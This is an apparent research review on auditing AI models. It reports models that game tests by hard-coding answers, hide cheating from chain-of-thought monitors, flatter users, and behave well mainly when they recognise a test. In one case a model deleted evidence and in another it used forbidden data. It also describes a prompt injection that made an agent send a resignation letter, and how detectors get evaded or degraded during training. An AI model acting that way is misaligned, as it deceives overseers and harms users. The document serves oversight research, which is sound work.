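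Kaufmann and colleagues say two rewards are in conflict if no text can satisfy both. In the OpenAI experiment, the model had to work out a cheat to pass the tests dishonestly, but its text could not mention one without being penalized. Rewards are orthogonal if some text satisfies both. For example, a developer might reward a model for reasoning in capital letters. The model could still plan its cheat openly in capitals, and a detector could still read the plan. Rewards are aligned if writing text that earns one also helps the model earn the other, as when a developer rewards sound steps in a mathematical argument and those steps lead to the right answer. Kaufmann and colleagues predict that only conflict makes the chain of thought less informative.

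They tested this by training models with different pairs of rewards on two tasks. In the first, a model inserted hidden flaws into code, and a detector looked for reasoning about them. In the second, the model tracked a series of coin flips, and the detector looked for reasoning about the coin. In the coin task, a penalty on the length of the reasoning conflicted with getting the answer right. The model began to abbreviate, so the text no longer showed clearly what it was reasoning about.

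In both tasks, conflicting rewards made the chain of thought much less useful to the detector, while orthogonal and aligned rewards left it useful. Conflicting rewards were also much harder for the models to learn. Kaufmann and colleagues think this is because language models have a strong tendency to reason openly, which only strong pressure overcomes. That might explain why rewarding concealment didn't produce it in some earlier experiments.

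Their framework covers the chain of thought, but a developer could ask the same question about an audit. Suppose the poetry target earns one reward when the judge finds little sycophancy and another when users rate it highly. An honest review can earn both if users reward advice that turns out to be useful, but if users such as the teacher give higher ratings for praise, the target can do well on both only by flattering in a way the judge doesn't penalise. In Chen and colleagues' study, nothing in the training rewarded the target models for keeping their faults, which may partly explain why the repairs carried over to the audit.

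However, a conflict between honesty and reward doesn't always make models dishonest. Cundy and Gleave's simulated labellers preferred undetected lies, so the conflict existed from the start, but training with a sensitive enough probe still produced mostly honest models.

### Whether a detector left out of training stays reliable

Zhou and Tao could trust their hidden tests because those tests ran the code. An audit for deception or flattery has no such test, so the held-out check is usually another detector that makes its own errors. The earlier example with 1,000 invented models assumed that training on an audit left the held-out check as accurate as before, which spillover would make false.

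After the OpenAI result, one apparent solution was to train only on a model's outputs and keep the chain of thought as a held-out check. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, shows that this can fail even when no detector sees the reasoning during training. The paper describes two ways this happens. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalise the habit to its reasoning. Second, the model writes its reasoning before its answer, and each word depends on the earlier ones, so safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely. When the answer earns a reward, reinforcement learning strengthens everything that led to it, including the reasoning.

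Here the developer has followed the rule, unlike in the accidents where developers exposed the chain of thought to a reward by mistake. The paper introduces two countermeasures that gave a better combination of readable reasoning and task performance than ordinary training. In an audit, rewarding a target for what it says to the investigator could likewise change its chain of thought, even if the judge reads only the conversation.

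Spillover can also occur between probes. Zhou and Tao cite earlier experiments in which models that had learned to evade some probes could also evade probes they had not been trained against.

In 2026, researchers at Aether, the group Subramani founded, measured spillover among several detectors at once. Their design is close to the experiment that a reader of his essay had proposed. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems in which the code had to pass one visible test. The model could cheat by hard-coding the expected answer. Its reward, apart from a small penalty for length, was

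reward = test result − λ × suspicion

The test result was 1 or 0, and suspicion was a detector's score between 0 and 1. In many runs λ was 1, and in others it was 0.5 or rose gradually from 0 to 1. The researchers trained against one detector at a time and tracked the others' scores.

The researchers used two language models as detectors. Before training, DeepSeek's chat model distinguished cheats from honest code very well, and Anthropic's older Claude Haiku 3 did so fairly well. One version of each detector read only the answer, and another also read the chain of thought. The researchers added two probes, one for deception in general and one trained on cheating in these problems. As in Cundy and Gleave's study, the probes read the original model's activations while it processed the trained model's text, so any change in their scores came from what the trained model wrote, not from changes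 inside it.

### Evasion and degradation

The Aether researchers distinguish two ways in which a detector can get worse. Evasion means that cheats look less suspicious to it than before, and they measured this as the fall in the average suspicion score of cheats. Degradation means that the detector has become worse at telling cheats from honest answers. They measured this with d-prime, a statistic from signal detection theory:

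d′ = (mean suspicion of cheats − mean suspicion of honest answers) / standard deviation

The standard deviation here is the square root of the two groups' average variance. A d′ of 0 means the detector gives the two groups the same average score. The larger d′ is, the less their scores overlap.

An invented example shows how the two measures can disagree. Suppose cheats score 0.8 on average and honest answers 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group, so d′ is 4. A developer who flags everything above 0.6 catches about 98% of cheats. After training, cheats average 0.5 and honest answers 0.1. At the same threshold, the detector now flags only about 16% of cheats, so the model has evaded it, but d′ is still 4. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would again catch about 98%. Degradation is more serious because changing the threshold can't fix a detector whose scores no longer separate cheats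 from honest answers.

In one run, the researchers trained the model against the version of Haiku 3 that read the chain of thought. The version of the DeepSeek detector that also read the chain of thought was not used in that training, but its d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen cheat gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest answer, fell from 0.996 to 0.810. This means the detector went from ranking about one such pair in 250 wrongly to about one in five.

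The strong detector still rated the cheats as suspicious, but it had degraded because it now rated honest answers as suspicious too. This was probably because the model wrote them in much the same way as its cheats. The weak detectors gave the cheats scores near zero, and both probes rated everything as suspicious, so they could no longer distinguish cheats from honest code. A developer who checked only whether the strong detector still flagged cheats would have missed the change.

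### What the Aether experiment found

Across the runs, the strong language-model detectors were very hard to evade, and the model trained against them began cheating only when the penalty was very low. Training against them also seemed to make most of the other detectors better at recognising cheating.

Training against the weak detectors had worse effects. A model that learned to evade one version of Haiku 3 could usually evade the other, so one version would be a poor held-out check for training against the other. This training also seemed to degrade the probes. Training against a probe seemed to strongly degrade all the language-model detectors, perhaps even more than it degraded the other probe. The researchers could not have predicted beforehand whether spillover between probes and language models would make the detectors better or worse.

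Most detectors got slightly worse even when the reward included no detector. As the model cheated more, its answers became less like those on which the researchers had first tested the detectors. The researchers subtracted this decline when they estimated the effect of training against a detector. A developer watching a held-out check would see the two effects combined.

The strong detectors may not be safe to rely on. In the rare cases where a strong detector scored cheats as slightly less suspicious, the weak detectors' scores fell at least as much. If a more capable model learned to fool the strong detector, the weaker ones might offer no protection. But this extrapolates from small changes, often from a score of 1.0 to 0.9.

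Held-out detectors also seemed more likely to be evaded than degraded, in which case a developer could recover some of their value by recalibrating their thresholds after training. The researchers were unsure how seriously to take this result. They expect that a developer who trains against language-model detectors and checks the result with probes, or the reverse, will often be fine, with some chance of a bad failure. They advise developers not to rely on a held-out check without a specific reason to think training has left it intact.

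These results come from a few dozen runs of one model on one task, and many of the estimates have wide confidence intervals. The degradation averages include only runs in which cheating exceeded 10% at some point, because the researchers wanted to know what happens when a model learns to cheat. They are more confident that spillover occurs than they are in the size of any particular effect. They can't yet explain why some detectors degraded more when the model trained against a different detector than when it trained against them.

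## Investigators that are retrained as the target changes

A fixed detector misses the same kinds of behaviour throughout training, and reinforcement learning can push a model towards them. One proposed remedy is to keep training the investigator too, so that it learns to detect these behaviours as the target adopts them. The two models then play a game in which the investigator earns reward for finding unwanted behaviour and the target earns reward when the investigator finds less of it.

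### The two players' objective

Write F(i, t) for the share of conversations between investigator i and target t in which the judge flags the target, and U(t) for how well the target does its ordinary work. Training pushes the investigator to raise F(i, t). It pushes the target to raise

U(t) − λ F(i, t)

where λ sets how much a flag costs. The formula needs U(t) because a target that refused to discuss poetry would never flatter a poet. The developer wants the target that does best against the investigator that is hardest on it:

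max over t of min over i of [U(t) − λ F(i, t)]

The table illustrates this with invented numbers for two rounds of the poetry audit. The investigator can seek praise for the bad poems in three ways: showing enthusiasm, mentioning the teacher's late wife, or claiming that a publisher admired them. The middle columns give the share of conversations in which the target flatters the teacher.

| Stage | Enthusiasm | Late wife | Publisher | Flattery the investigator finds |
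|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, all three used equally | 10% | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| Round 1: investigator trains | 10% | 60% | 30% | 56% |
| Round 1: target trains | 10% | 10% | 30% | 11% |
| Round 2: investigator trains | 10% | 10% | 30% | 28% |
| Round 2: target trains | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the first round, the investigator learns to mention the late wife in 90% of its conversations and each of the other appeals in 5%. The target trains on those conversations, and the score falls from 56% to 11%. A developer who stopped there would miss that the target still flatters the teacher 30% of the time when he brings up the publisher. In the second round, the investigator mentions the publisher in 90% of its conversations, and training the target on them fixes that weakness too. The final score of 10% is barely lower than 11%, but it is much better evidence because no mix of the three appeals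 would now produce a higher score.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

If the target also cannot flatter less without losing more in usefulness than it gains, the game has reached an equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing alone. The developer could then say that no investigator of this kind would find flattery in more than 10% of conversations. This claim is stronger than any fixed audit supports because it covers investigators the developer never ran.

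The claim holds only for conversations the investigator can produce. If the target flatters 70% of users who have chatted with it for a hundred messages, but the investigator always stops at thirty, the game can reach its equilibrium without changing that behaviour.

The judge must also be accurate. If it checks for praise but ignores cheerful help with the print order, the investigator gets no reward for drawing out that help, so it won't learn to look for it. Further rounds make the investigator better at finding what the judge already recognises, but they don't correct what the judge misses.

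Training also may not reach an equilibrium. Repairing the target's weakness for publishers might bring back its weakness for late wives, and the investigator and the target could keep cycling through the same attacks and repairs.

No published study appears to have used the score from a conversing investigator and judge as the target's reward while also training the investigator. Researchers have built parts of this setup.

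### Training an investigator

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained an investigator against a fixed target. Several of them belong to Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds tools for overseeing AI systems. Their investigator writes a single prompt, with no follow-ups, and tries to make the target produce a chosen response.

It is hard to find a prompt that leads to a given response, but running the target on a prompt is an easy way to get its response. Li and colleagues therefore ran Llama 3.1 8B on a large collection of prompts and fine-tuned the investigator to predict each prompt from its response. The investigator learned to write prompts on the right subject, though they often failed to produce the exact response.

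In the next stage, preference training, the investigator wrote several prompts for each desired response, and training favoured the ones that made the target more likely to give it. This worked so well that the investigator sometimes relied on a single strategy. For example, to get the phrase "most inexhaustible source of magic", it wrote a prompt telling the target to repeat the phrase.

To find other approaches, Li and colleagues used a version of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, an optimisation method from 1956. Each round trains a new investigator with the reward

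log p(response | prompt) − λ log p_earlier(prompt | response)

The first term is high when the prompt makes the target likely to give the response. The second penalizes prompts that investigators from earlier rounds would probably have written. In a later round, the investigator got the phrase about magic by writing the start of a J.K. Rowling quotation, which the target completed. The finished investigator is a mixture of the models from all rounds.

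For behaviours that no fixed string can capture, a verifier model checks each response against a written description. The investigator first works out a response that fits the description, then looks for a prompt that would produce it. Generating the prompt directly from the description worked much worse.

On 50 harmful requests from a standard test set, the investigator succeeded 42% of the time after the first stage and 98% after preference training. The mixture of all rounds also reached 98%, with far more varied prompts. Li and colleagues report 100% in their main comparison with other methods, although they note that the grader sometimes counts a harmless response as a success. The full method elicited 85% of a set of common misconceptions, compared with 82% for the first stage alone, and 81% of a set of disturbing behaviours adapted from a psychiatric manual, compared with 76%.

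The investigator wrote 25 prompts for every request and kept the best, so these figures do not measure how often the target misbehaves. If each prompt had an independent 7% chance of working, at least one of the 25 would work about 84% of the time.

The prompts also worked much less often on models outside the Llama family. Prompts written for Llama 3.1 8B worked on 98% of the harmful requests with a larger Llama, but on at most 28% with GPT-4o and 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Better defences in those two models may explain some of the drop, but it still suggests why an investigator might need retraining once its target has changed a lot.

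### When the behaviour is too rare to sample

The investigator's job gets harder as the target improves. If the target flatters in only one conversation out of ten thousand, the investigator gets no reward for nearly every attempt, and reinforcement learning has almost no successes to reinforce. Transluce later developed the propensity bound, or PRBO, for this situation. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on the lab's work, Schwettmann (2025) describes the idea as drawing samples from a separate proposal model to get a smoother reward.

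The proposal model gives the unwanted response more readily than the target does. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), which uses the method to train an investigator, gives the reward for a prompt x and a proposed response y as

λ S(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)

where S scores how strongly the response shows the behaviour, p is the target's probability of giving that response and q is the proposal model's.

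Suppose there are two flattering replies with the same score. The proposal model gives each half the time, and the target gives each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Leaving aside the score, the reward is the natural logarithm of 0.0001 / 0.5, or about −8.5. If a better prompt raises the target's probability of each reply to 1 in 1,000, the reward rises to about −6.2. With 100 ordinary samples per prompt, the samples would probably contain no flattery in either case, so the investigator would learn nothing from the improvement.

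In the same example, the target's total probability of giving one of the two replies is 0.0002, whose logarithm is also −8.5. If the target could flatter in other ways that the proposal model never tries, the true rate would be higher. The average of this reward over the proposal model's responses is therefore a lower bound on the logarithm of the true rate. The bound is closer when the proposal model better imitates how the target misbehaves.

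According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, which profiles Transluce, the lab used PRBO to search versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. Its agents found previously unknown behaviours, including encouraging self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts. Schwettmann cautions that these methods find situations in which a model may misbehave but do not measure how likely those situations are in real use.

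*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a related method that searches for bad answers during the target's own training. A second model learns to produce bad answers that the target could give to a prompt, so that training can make them less likely even if the target rarely gives them. Unlike an investigator, which searches through prompts, this method searches through answers.

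### Training a hacker and an auditor together

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained both sides of a similar game in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. Their "auditor" is a small classifier, not an agent that holds conversations. It uses a reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability, A, that a response's high reward did not come from reward hacking. Its opponent, the "hacker", is a copy of the language model that they plan to train later.

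In the first stage, the hacker earns

reward + 0.5 × log A

and also pays a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. It does best with responses that the reward model likes and the auditor believes. The auditor learns to tell these responses from ones that people preferred. After a warm-up, Beigi and colleagues update the auditor only while the hacker is fooling it, because a hacker that always loses gets little useful feedback. They also keep a store of up to 1,000 old exploits and mix them into the auditor's training, so that it doesn't forget tricks the hacker has stopped using. This is a partial answer to the problem of players who go round in circles.

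In the second stage, they freeze the auditor and train a fresh copy of the model with the reward

reward × A^γ

The reward model had scored 500 honest responses and 500 exploits almost equally, but the auditor's estimates of A averaged 0.89 for the honest responses and 0.21 for the exploits. With γ set to 2, a response with an A of 0.89 keeps about 79% of its reward, and one with an A of 0.21 keeps about 4%.

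With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model gave in to a user's disagreement on 72% of sycophancy tests and gamed 61% of programming tasks, for example by hard-coding outputs. With the auditor, these rates fell to just under 40% and just under 20%, respectively. The rates before reinforcement learning were 36% and 4%, so training with the auditor left sycophancy close to its starting level but still made gaming much more common.

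Rewarding the hacker for evading the auditor seems to have reduced gaming in the final model. When Beigi and colleagues cut the weight on evasion from 0.5 to 0.1, the final model gamed about 30% of the programming tasks instead of 18%. Raising the weight to 1 brought gaming slightly below 18% but made the model less helpful. When they gave the hacker the same reward as the final model, it found far fewer exploits, because honest, high-quality answers also earned that reward.

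The auditor generalised unevenly. An auditor trained on sycophancy detected needlessly long answers nearly as well as one trained to detect those. But transfer to or from programming tasks was weak, with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. The hacker's behaviour generalised more readily. Training it to cheat on coding tasks raised its sycophancy from 36% to 59%, although nothing rewarded sycophancy.

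Beigi and colleagues argue that freezing the auditor is safe because it has already faced an opponent trained to evade it, and ordinary training applies milder pressure. That may be true for a run of this length. But the final model also gets more reward whenever A rises, so training still pushes it to find the auditor's remaining errors, and the auditor can no longer adapt. The method also needs access to a reward model's internals and addresses only exploitation of that reward model's mistakes. It can't show how a target would respond to an investigator that kept adapting its questions.

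### An automated attacker in a commercial product

OpenAI has run a loop closer to the full game, but for the narrower problem of prompt injection in its ChatGPT Atlas browser. A model in Atlas can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf, so an attacker can inject instructions by hiding them in a web page or an email.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to find prompt injections. This attacker proposes an injection, a simulator runs the browser agent on it, and the attacker receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise the injection several times before choosing a final version. It has an advantage over outside attackers because they do not see the agent's full reasoning.

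In one case, the attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI reports that the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports.

OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, concentrating on attacks that still succeed. By December 2025 it had released one such version to all Atlas users. It also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. OpenAI's account shows that a developer can run such a loop on a product, but it gives no success rates from before or after the training, so readers can't tell how much safer the product became. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'",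 which suggests that it does not expect the game to reach an equilibrium soon.

### Why a hidden aim is harder to remove

Prompt injection suits this kind of training unusually well. The harmful goal comes from the attacker, and the agent gains nothing by obeying. The agent earns full reward by ignoring the email and writing the out-of-office reply, so it can easily learn to succeed honestly. The developer can also check whether the resignation letter was sent without relying on a judge's opinion.

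If a model has an unwanted aim, a lower F may mean only that it no longer acts on the aim in the kinds of conversation the investigator produces. A better investigator makes this less likely because it covers more kinds of conversation. But the judge cannot tell whether the aim is gone, because the model behaves well in those conversations either way and there is no record, such as a letter in an outbox, to check.

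The two problems also differ in who looks for the remaining weaknesses. A flaw in a browser agent does harm only if an attacker finds it, whereas a model with a hidden aim could itself search millions of real conversations for an opportunity, and would need only one that the investigator could not convincingly imitate. A low failure rate may be acceptable for flattery, but it offers little reassurance if the model chooses when to fail.

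Chen and colleagues' repairs partly fit this explanation, since results on their held-out audit improved much more for prompt injection than for deception. But their small models had no known hidden aims, so the difference must have had another cause. Perhaps lying under pressure is harder to train away.

### Frozen and retrained detectors

Retraining an investigator widens the range of situations in which the target must behave well, but retraining a detector that reads the target's internals may do more damage. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda is more concerned about methods that regularly retrain the detector, for example by retraining a probe every 100 training steps, than about methods that leave it frozen.

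A simple probe measures a model's activations along one direction, which might signal whether the model is lying. If the developer trains the model against a frozen probe, the model may keep lying while the signal moves to another direction. Nanda thinks the developer could then probably train a new probe to find it. But if the developer retrains the probe throughout, training penalises the signal in each new direction as soon as the probe finds it. This may continue until no probe of that kind can read the signal, whether or not the model has stopped lying. Nanda concedes that retraining the probe would probably make this kind of training more effective at changing behaviour, so developers would have a reason to do it.

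The danger may also depend on how training uses the probe's score. Nanda's post distinguishes adding the score to a reward from differentiating through the probe, which means calculating how each activation should change to lower the score. Differentiating through the probe gives the model much stronger guidance on how to defeat it.

One commenter on the post doubted that retraining a probe makes matters worse. The commenter argued that if a model has moved a signal once and a new probe can still read it, the signal will probably stay readable after the next move too. A reply argued that repeated retraining puts far more pressure on the model to make the signal unreadable to any probe, and will eventually do so. Nanda says his own intuitions need testing.

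Beigi and colleagues retrained their auditor repeatedly in the first stage, but the auditor read the activations of a frozen reward model. The hacker could change only the text it wrote, not how the reward model represented that text, so their results don't test Nanda's worry directly.

The worry applies in a weaker form to audits. If no retrained investigator can elicit bad behavior, the target at least behaves well in all the conversations those investigators can reach, which is much of what the developer wanted. But a new investigator built in the same way would also find nothing, so it would be a poor held-out check. If the developer also retrained the judge to catch ever subtler signs of insincerity, training the target against it could remove the signs without removing the insincerity, as might happen with a probe.

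### When the search is too strong

An investigator that learns to maximise F will look for anything the judge flags, whether or not it matters. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* warns that enough optimisation pressure might make any model look misaligned. A developer who presents the investigator's findings as evidence of danger therefore needs to show that the search was not strong enough to have this effect.

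In one harmless example from Li and colleagues' results, the investigator had to make the target support the false claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator wrote a dramatic first-person account of being bitten, and the target replied in the same style, explaining that an enzyme in the vampire's saliva alters the victim's DNA. The response supported the claim, which was what the verifier checked, but most readers would call it fiction. If the developer used this result to train the target, the target might become worse at writing stories without becoming more truthful.

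Li and colleagues tried to limit such results. They rewarded prompts that read like natural language, and for harmful requests they added a judge to check that the responses were really harmful. Neither measure accounts for how often anyone would write the prompt. Suppose one prompt produces flattery 60% of the time but occurs in one conversation out of ten million, while another produces it 2% of the time and occurs in one out of a hundred. The investigator's reward is 30 times as high for the first prompt, although the second causes more than 3,000 times as much flattery in use. Schwettmann suggests measuring behaviour on real user data where a developer has it, and Transluce is building simulated users for comparing models without such data.

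## When the target learns to recognise an audit

The scenes an investigator invents differ from ordinary use in ways that a target can learn to notice. In the poetry audit, the teacher always states the size of the print run and pushes harder for praise with each message, and the file reader always returns a clean manuscript. Real users leave out the facts, paste in half a poem and change the subject. A target trained on hundreds of audit conversations might learn to be honest about bad poems in general, or only in conversations with these features. Both behaviours get the same reward, because every training conversation has the features.

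Suppose that before training the target flatters in 10% of conversations, both in the audit and in use. After training, it never flatters when it recognises an audit, which it does 90% of the time, and still flatters in 10% of all other conversations. The audit now finds flattery in

0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 10% = 1%

of conversations. If one ordinary conversation in a thousand happens to look like an audit, the rate in use is 9.99%. The audit score has improved tenfold and users would notice no difference.

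The developer could try discarding the conversations in which the target says it is in a test. Suppose the target recognises 900 of 1,000 audit conversations as tests and flatters only in 10 of the other 100. If it always mentions the test when it recognises one, discarding those 900 leaves 10 cases in 100, the true rate. If it mentions the test only half the time, 550 conversations remain and the estimate is 1.8%. If it mentions the test nine times out of ten, the estimate is still only about 5%, half the true rate.

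### How often Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was in a test

Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to its *System Card* (2025), the model's score for misaligned behaviour in automated audits was less than half that of Claude Sonnet 4, the company's previous best. But in about 13% of the audit transcripts, it refused or objected because it suspected a test or a trick. In a clumsy test for political sycophancy, the simulated user kept reversing their opinions. The model replied that people don't change their minds that way and that it thought the user was testing it.

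The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar change in an early version of the model. The model commented on being in an evaluation in 16.6% of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. But it did only about as well as earlier models when the institute asked it directly whether a scenario was a test. Training had apparently made the model more likely to act on its suspicion without making it much better at spotting tests.

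Anthropic also tested the model on honeypots, scenarios that offer a tempting chance to misbehave. The model never misbehaved, but it often said that it was in a test. Anthropic then suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test and ran the scenarios again.

| Scenes | Sonnet 4.5 said it was a test | Misaligned actions | Misaligned actions with recognition suppressed (highest result) | Misaligned actions by Sonnet 4 |
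|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots very similar to scenes used in training | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Chances to help with financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

### What happened when Anthropic suppressed the recognition

Anthropic looked for directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent fiction or testing. Some were features from a sparse autoencoder, such as one for "fake or suspicious content" that had become more active on the honeypots during post-training. Others came from comparing the activations for a sentence that called a scenario fictional with those for a sentence that called it real. Anthropic then steered the model away from one direction at a time.

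Steering along any of the 14 directions made the model talk less about tests. On the 100 honeypots, most directions either had no effect or raised the rate of misaligned actions to 1–5%, and the strongest raised it to 8–9%. Steering along ten random features produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model was not enough to make it misbehave.

In one scene, the model played a company's AI assistant that had been sharing the company's confidential techniques with students, and it had a chance to delete the evidence before a compliance scan. Normally it refused, without mentioning a test. With one of the directions suppressed, it deleted the files. This suggests that recognition can affect behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it, a problem that throwing out transcripts cannot fix. But the model also skipped its usual reasoning, so the steering may have impaired its judgement.

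Anthropic repeated the experiment in automated audits with 50 seed instructions. Suppressing several of the directions made the model's behaviour more concerning. Mostly, it became more willing to follow harmful instructions or go along with a leading scenario. In one audit, the model had to compete with others to build a content filter and had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". It normally left the data out, but with the feature for suspicious content suppressed, it used the data and stated that this violated the policy. No version of the experiment made Sonnet 4.5 worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1 in the audits.

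How much of the improvement came from recognition depends heavily on the test. The strongest suppression undid most of the gain over Sonnet 4 on the honeypots that resembled training, but most of the gain on research sabotage remained. Both estimates are rough. They may overstate the role of recognition, because the strongest of 14 results probably exaggerates the typical effect and a direction that represents testing may also represent something about ethics. They may also understate it, because the steering may not have removed all of the recognition.

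Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, and suggests that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Even if that is right, the audit would make the model look safer than it is.

In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz also concludes that recognition was not the main reason for the better scores. He points out that the model improved on tests it could not have told apart from real use, because the situations in them could easily arise in real use. Anthropic adds that the model's behaviour in early trials with users broadly matched its behaviour in testing.

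### Whether training on test-like scenes caused it

Anthropic said at the time that it didn't fully understand where the behaviour came from, but it expected a connection with its safety training, which had begun to cover behaviour broadly similar to some of what the audits tested. Kutasov and colleagues later reported that this training included staged dilemmas resembling Anthropic's tests for blackmail and sabotage, and that Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 were the only released models trained on them. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations unlike those dilemmas it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models.

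The honeypots in which Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test over 80% of the time were also very similar to its training scenes. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, likewise attributes most of the model's awareness of being tested to its alignment training.

But training on staged dilemmas can't be the only cause. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5, which had no such training, scored about as high for evaluation awareness in its audits as Sonnet 4.5 did, though it discussed the possibility of a test in fewer than 10% of them. Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, talks about tests significantly more than earlier models, and its internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on its behaviour. OpenAI found that its o3 model and later ones reasoned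 more about their situation as reinforcement learning made them more capable, so awareness can grow without any safety training.

Safety training can also increase a model's awareness of its situation. The talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* describes how OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini learned to reason about rules against scheming. Their rate of scheming fell by a factor of about 30, but their situational awareness rose during the same training, which makes it harder to tell how much of the fall was real.

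The staged scenes may well have contributed to Sonnet 4.5's awareness, but the evidence doesn't isolate their effect. To measure it, researchers would need to train two copies of a model identically except for those scenes, then compare how often each copy recognised a test and how much that recognition changed its behaviour.

There is less doubt that a model's awareness of being tested can distort results. OpenAI cites its own work on o3 and Redwood Research's analysis of Sonnet 4.5 as evidence that this has already happened. In a later critique of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Redwood Research argues that alignment training and alignment assessments may fail together. If the training had left the model misaligned, the assessment would probably have been less reliable too. Training on test-like scenes could cause both failures by teaching a model what a test looks like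 without changing how it behaves in use.

### Training data that carried over to other situations

Kutasov and colleagues got better results from data that looked nothing like their tests. In one dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by getting around oversight, and asks the assistant for advice. The assistant gives a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution. The assistant itself faces no temptation in the conversation and has no tools it could misuse.

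Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour on the staged tests to about 1%. Training on staged dilemmas took about 85 million tokens to achieve the same result. The model trained on advice also did better on an automated audit that Kutasov and colleagues had kept out of training. This model is very unlikely to have done well on the staged tests by learning what they look like, since it had trained on nothing like them.

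The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, another copy of Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better. Without that step, misbehaviour on the staged tests was 19%, so changing the kind of scene was not enough on its own.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on invented documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. They think the documents work because a model without relevant safety training treats a staged test as the start of a dramatic story and continues it like science fiction. In one test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scene was not named Claude.

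Recognising that a scene is fictional may also make a model behave worse. An older model might commit blackmail because it is playing along with a story, while a newer one refuses because it suspects a test. The audit would then overstate how badly the older model behaves in real use and understate how badly the newer one does. Part of the apparent improvement would come from a change in how models respond to artificial scenes.

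### Making audits harder to recognise

One remedy is to make the scenes more realistic. For Sonnet 4.5's audits, Anthropic had a second model read each of the investigator's messages and reject implausible ones before the target saw them. This reduced evaluation awareness by about 25% and raised misaligned behaviour by about 5%.

Anthropic added a similar filter to Petri 2.0 and rewrote many of the seed instructions to give the investigator specific names and places, remove wording that hinted at a lack of oversight, and move the opportunities for misconduct to later in the conversation. Across the Claude models it tested, the filter alone reduced spoken awareness by a median of 37.2%, the new seeds alone by 21.7%, and the two together by 47.3%.

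Anthropic could not remove every clue, because some are essential to the test. In the poetry audit, a file reader that returns inconsistent text is a flaw in the environment that a better investigator would avoid, but the test depends on the teacher's terrible poems and the threat to his savings. Making the temptations less obvious also made the results harder to interpret. Some targets took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative after the changes, but when Anthropic read the transcripts, it found that they had often overlooked the opportunity. In those cases, a lower score doesn't show what the model would have done if it had noticed.

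Anthropic revised the seeds by hand until targets talked less about tests, which could favour scenes that targets recognise as tests without saying so. Choosing among models by an audit score carries a similar risk, because it can favour models that score better than they should. Anthropic expects silent recognition to have fallen as well, but says it has no concrete evidence of how much.

### The realism win rate

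Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, proposed a measure that doesn't depend on what the target says. They show a judge two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. They repeat this with each real transcript in a collection:

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge picks the audit / all pairs

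A judge that couldn't tell the two apart would give a rate of about 50%.

In one set of audits for cheating in programming, the investigator asked the target to fix a bug without changing the tests, one of which was impossible to pass. In the standard version of Petri, the investigator had to invent the system prompt, the tools and the code. These audits had an average win rate of 4.6%, so the judge spotted them about 95% of the time. When the investigator could use real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, the win rate rose to 32.8%. The judge was still right about two times out of three, but it called the transcript "too clean" much less often.

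The target, Sonnet 4.5, cheated about as often in the more realistic audits as in the others. Recognition may have little effect on cheating in such tasks, or the audits may still not have been realistic enough, since a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being audited. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheats more than Sonnet 4.5, cheated slightly more often in the realistic audits, but the margin of error was large.

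The win rate also doesn't quite measure the target's awareness, because the judge compares two finished transcripts, while the target sees only one conversation as it unfolds. The result also depends on which real transcripts the judge sees. In the main comparison, these were 25 of Kissane's own coding sessions, which involved less serious matters than a typical audit.

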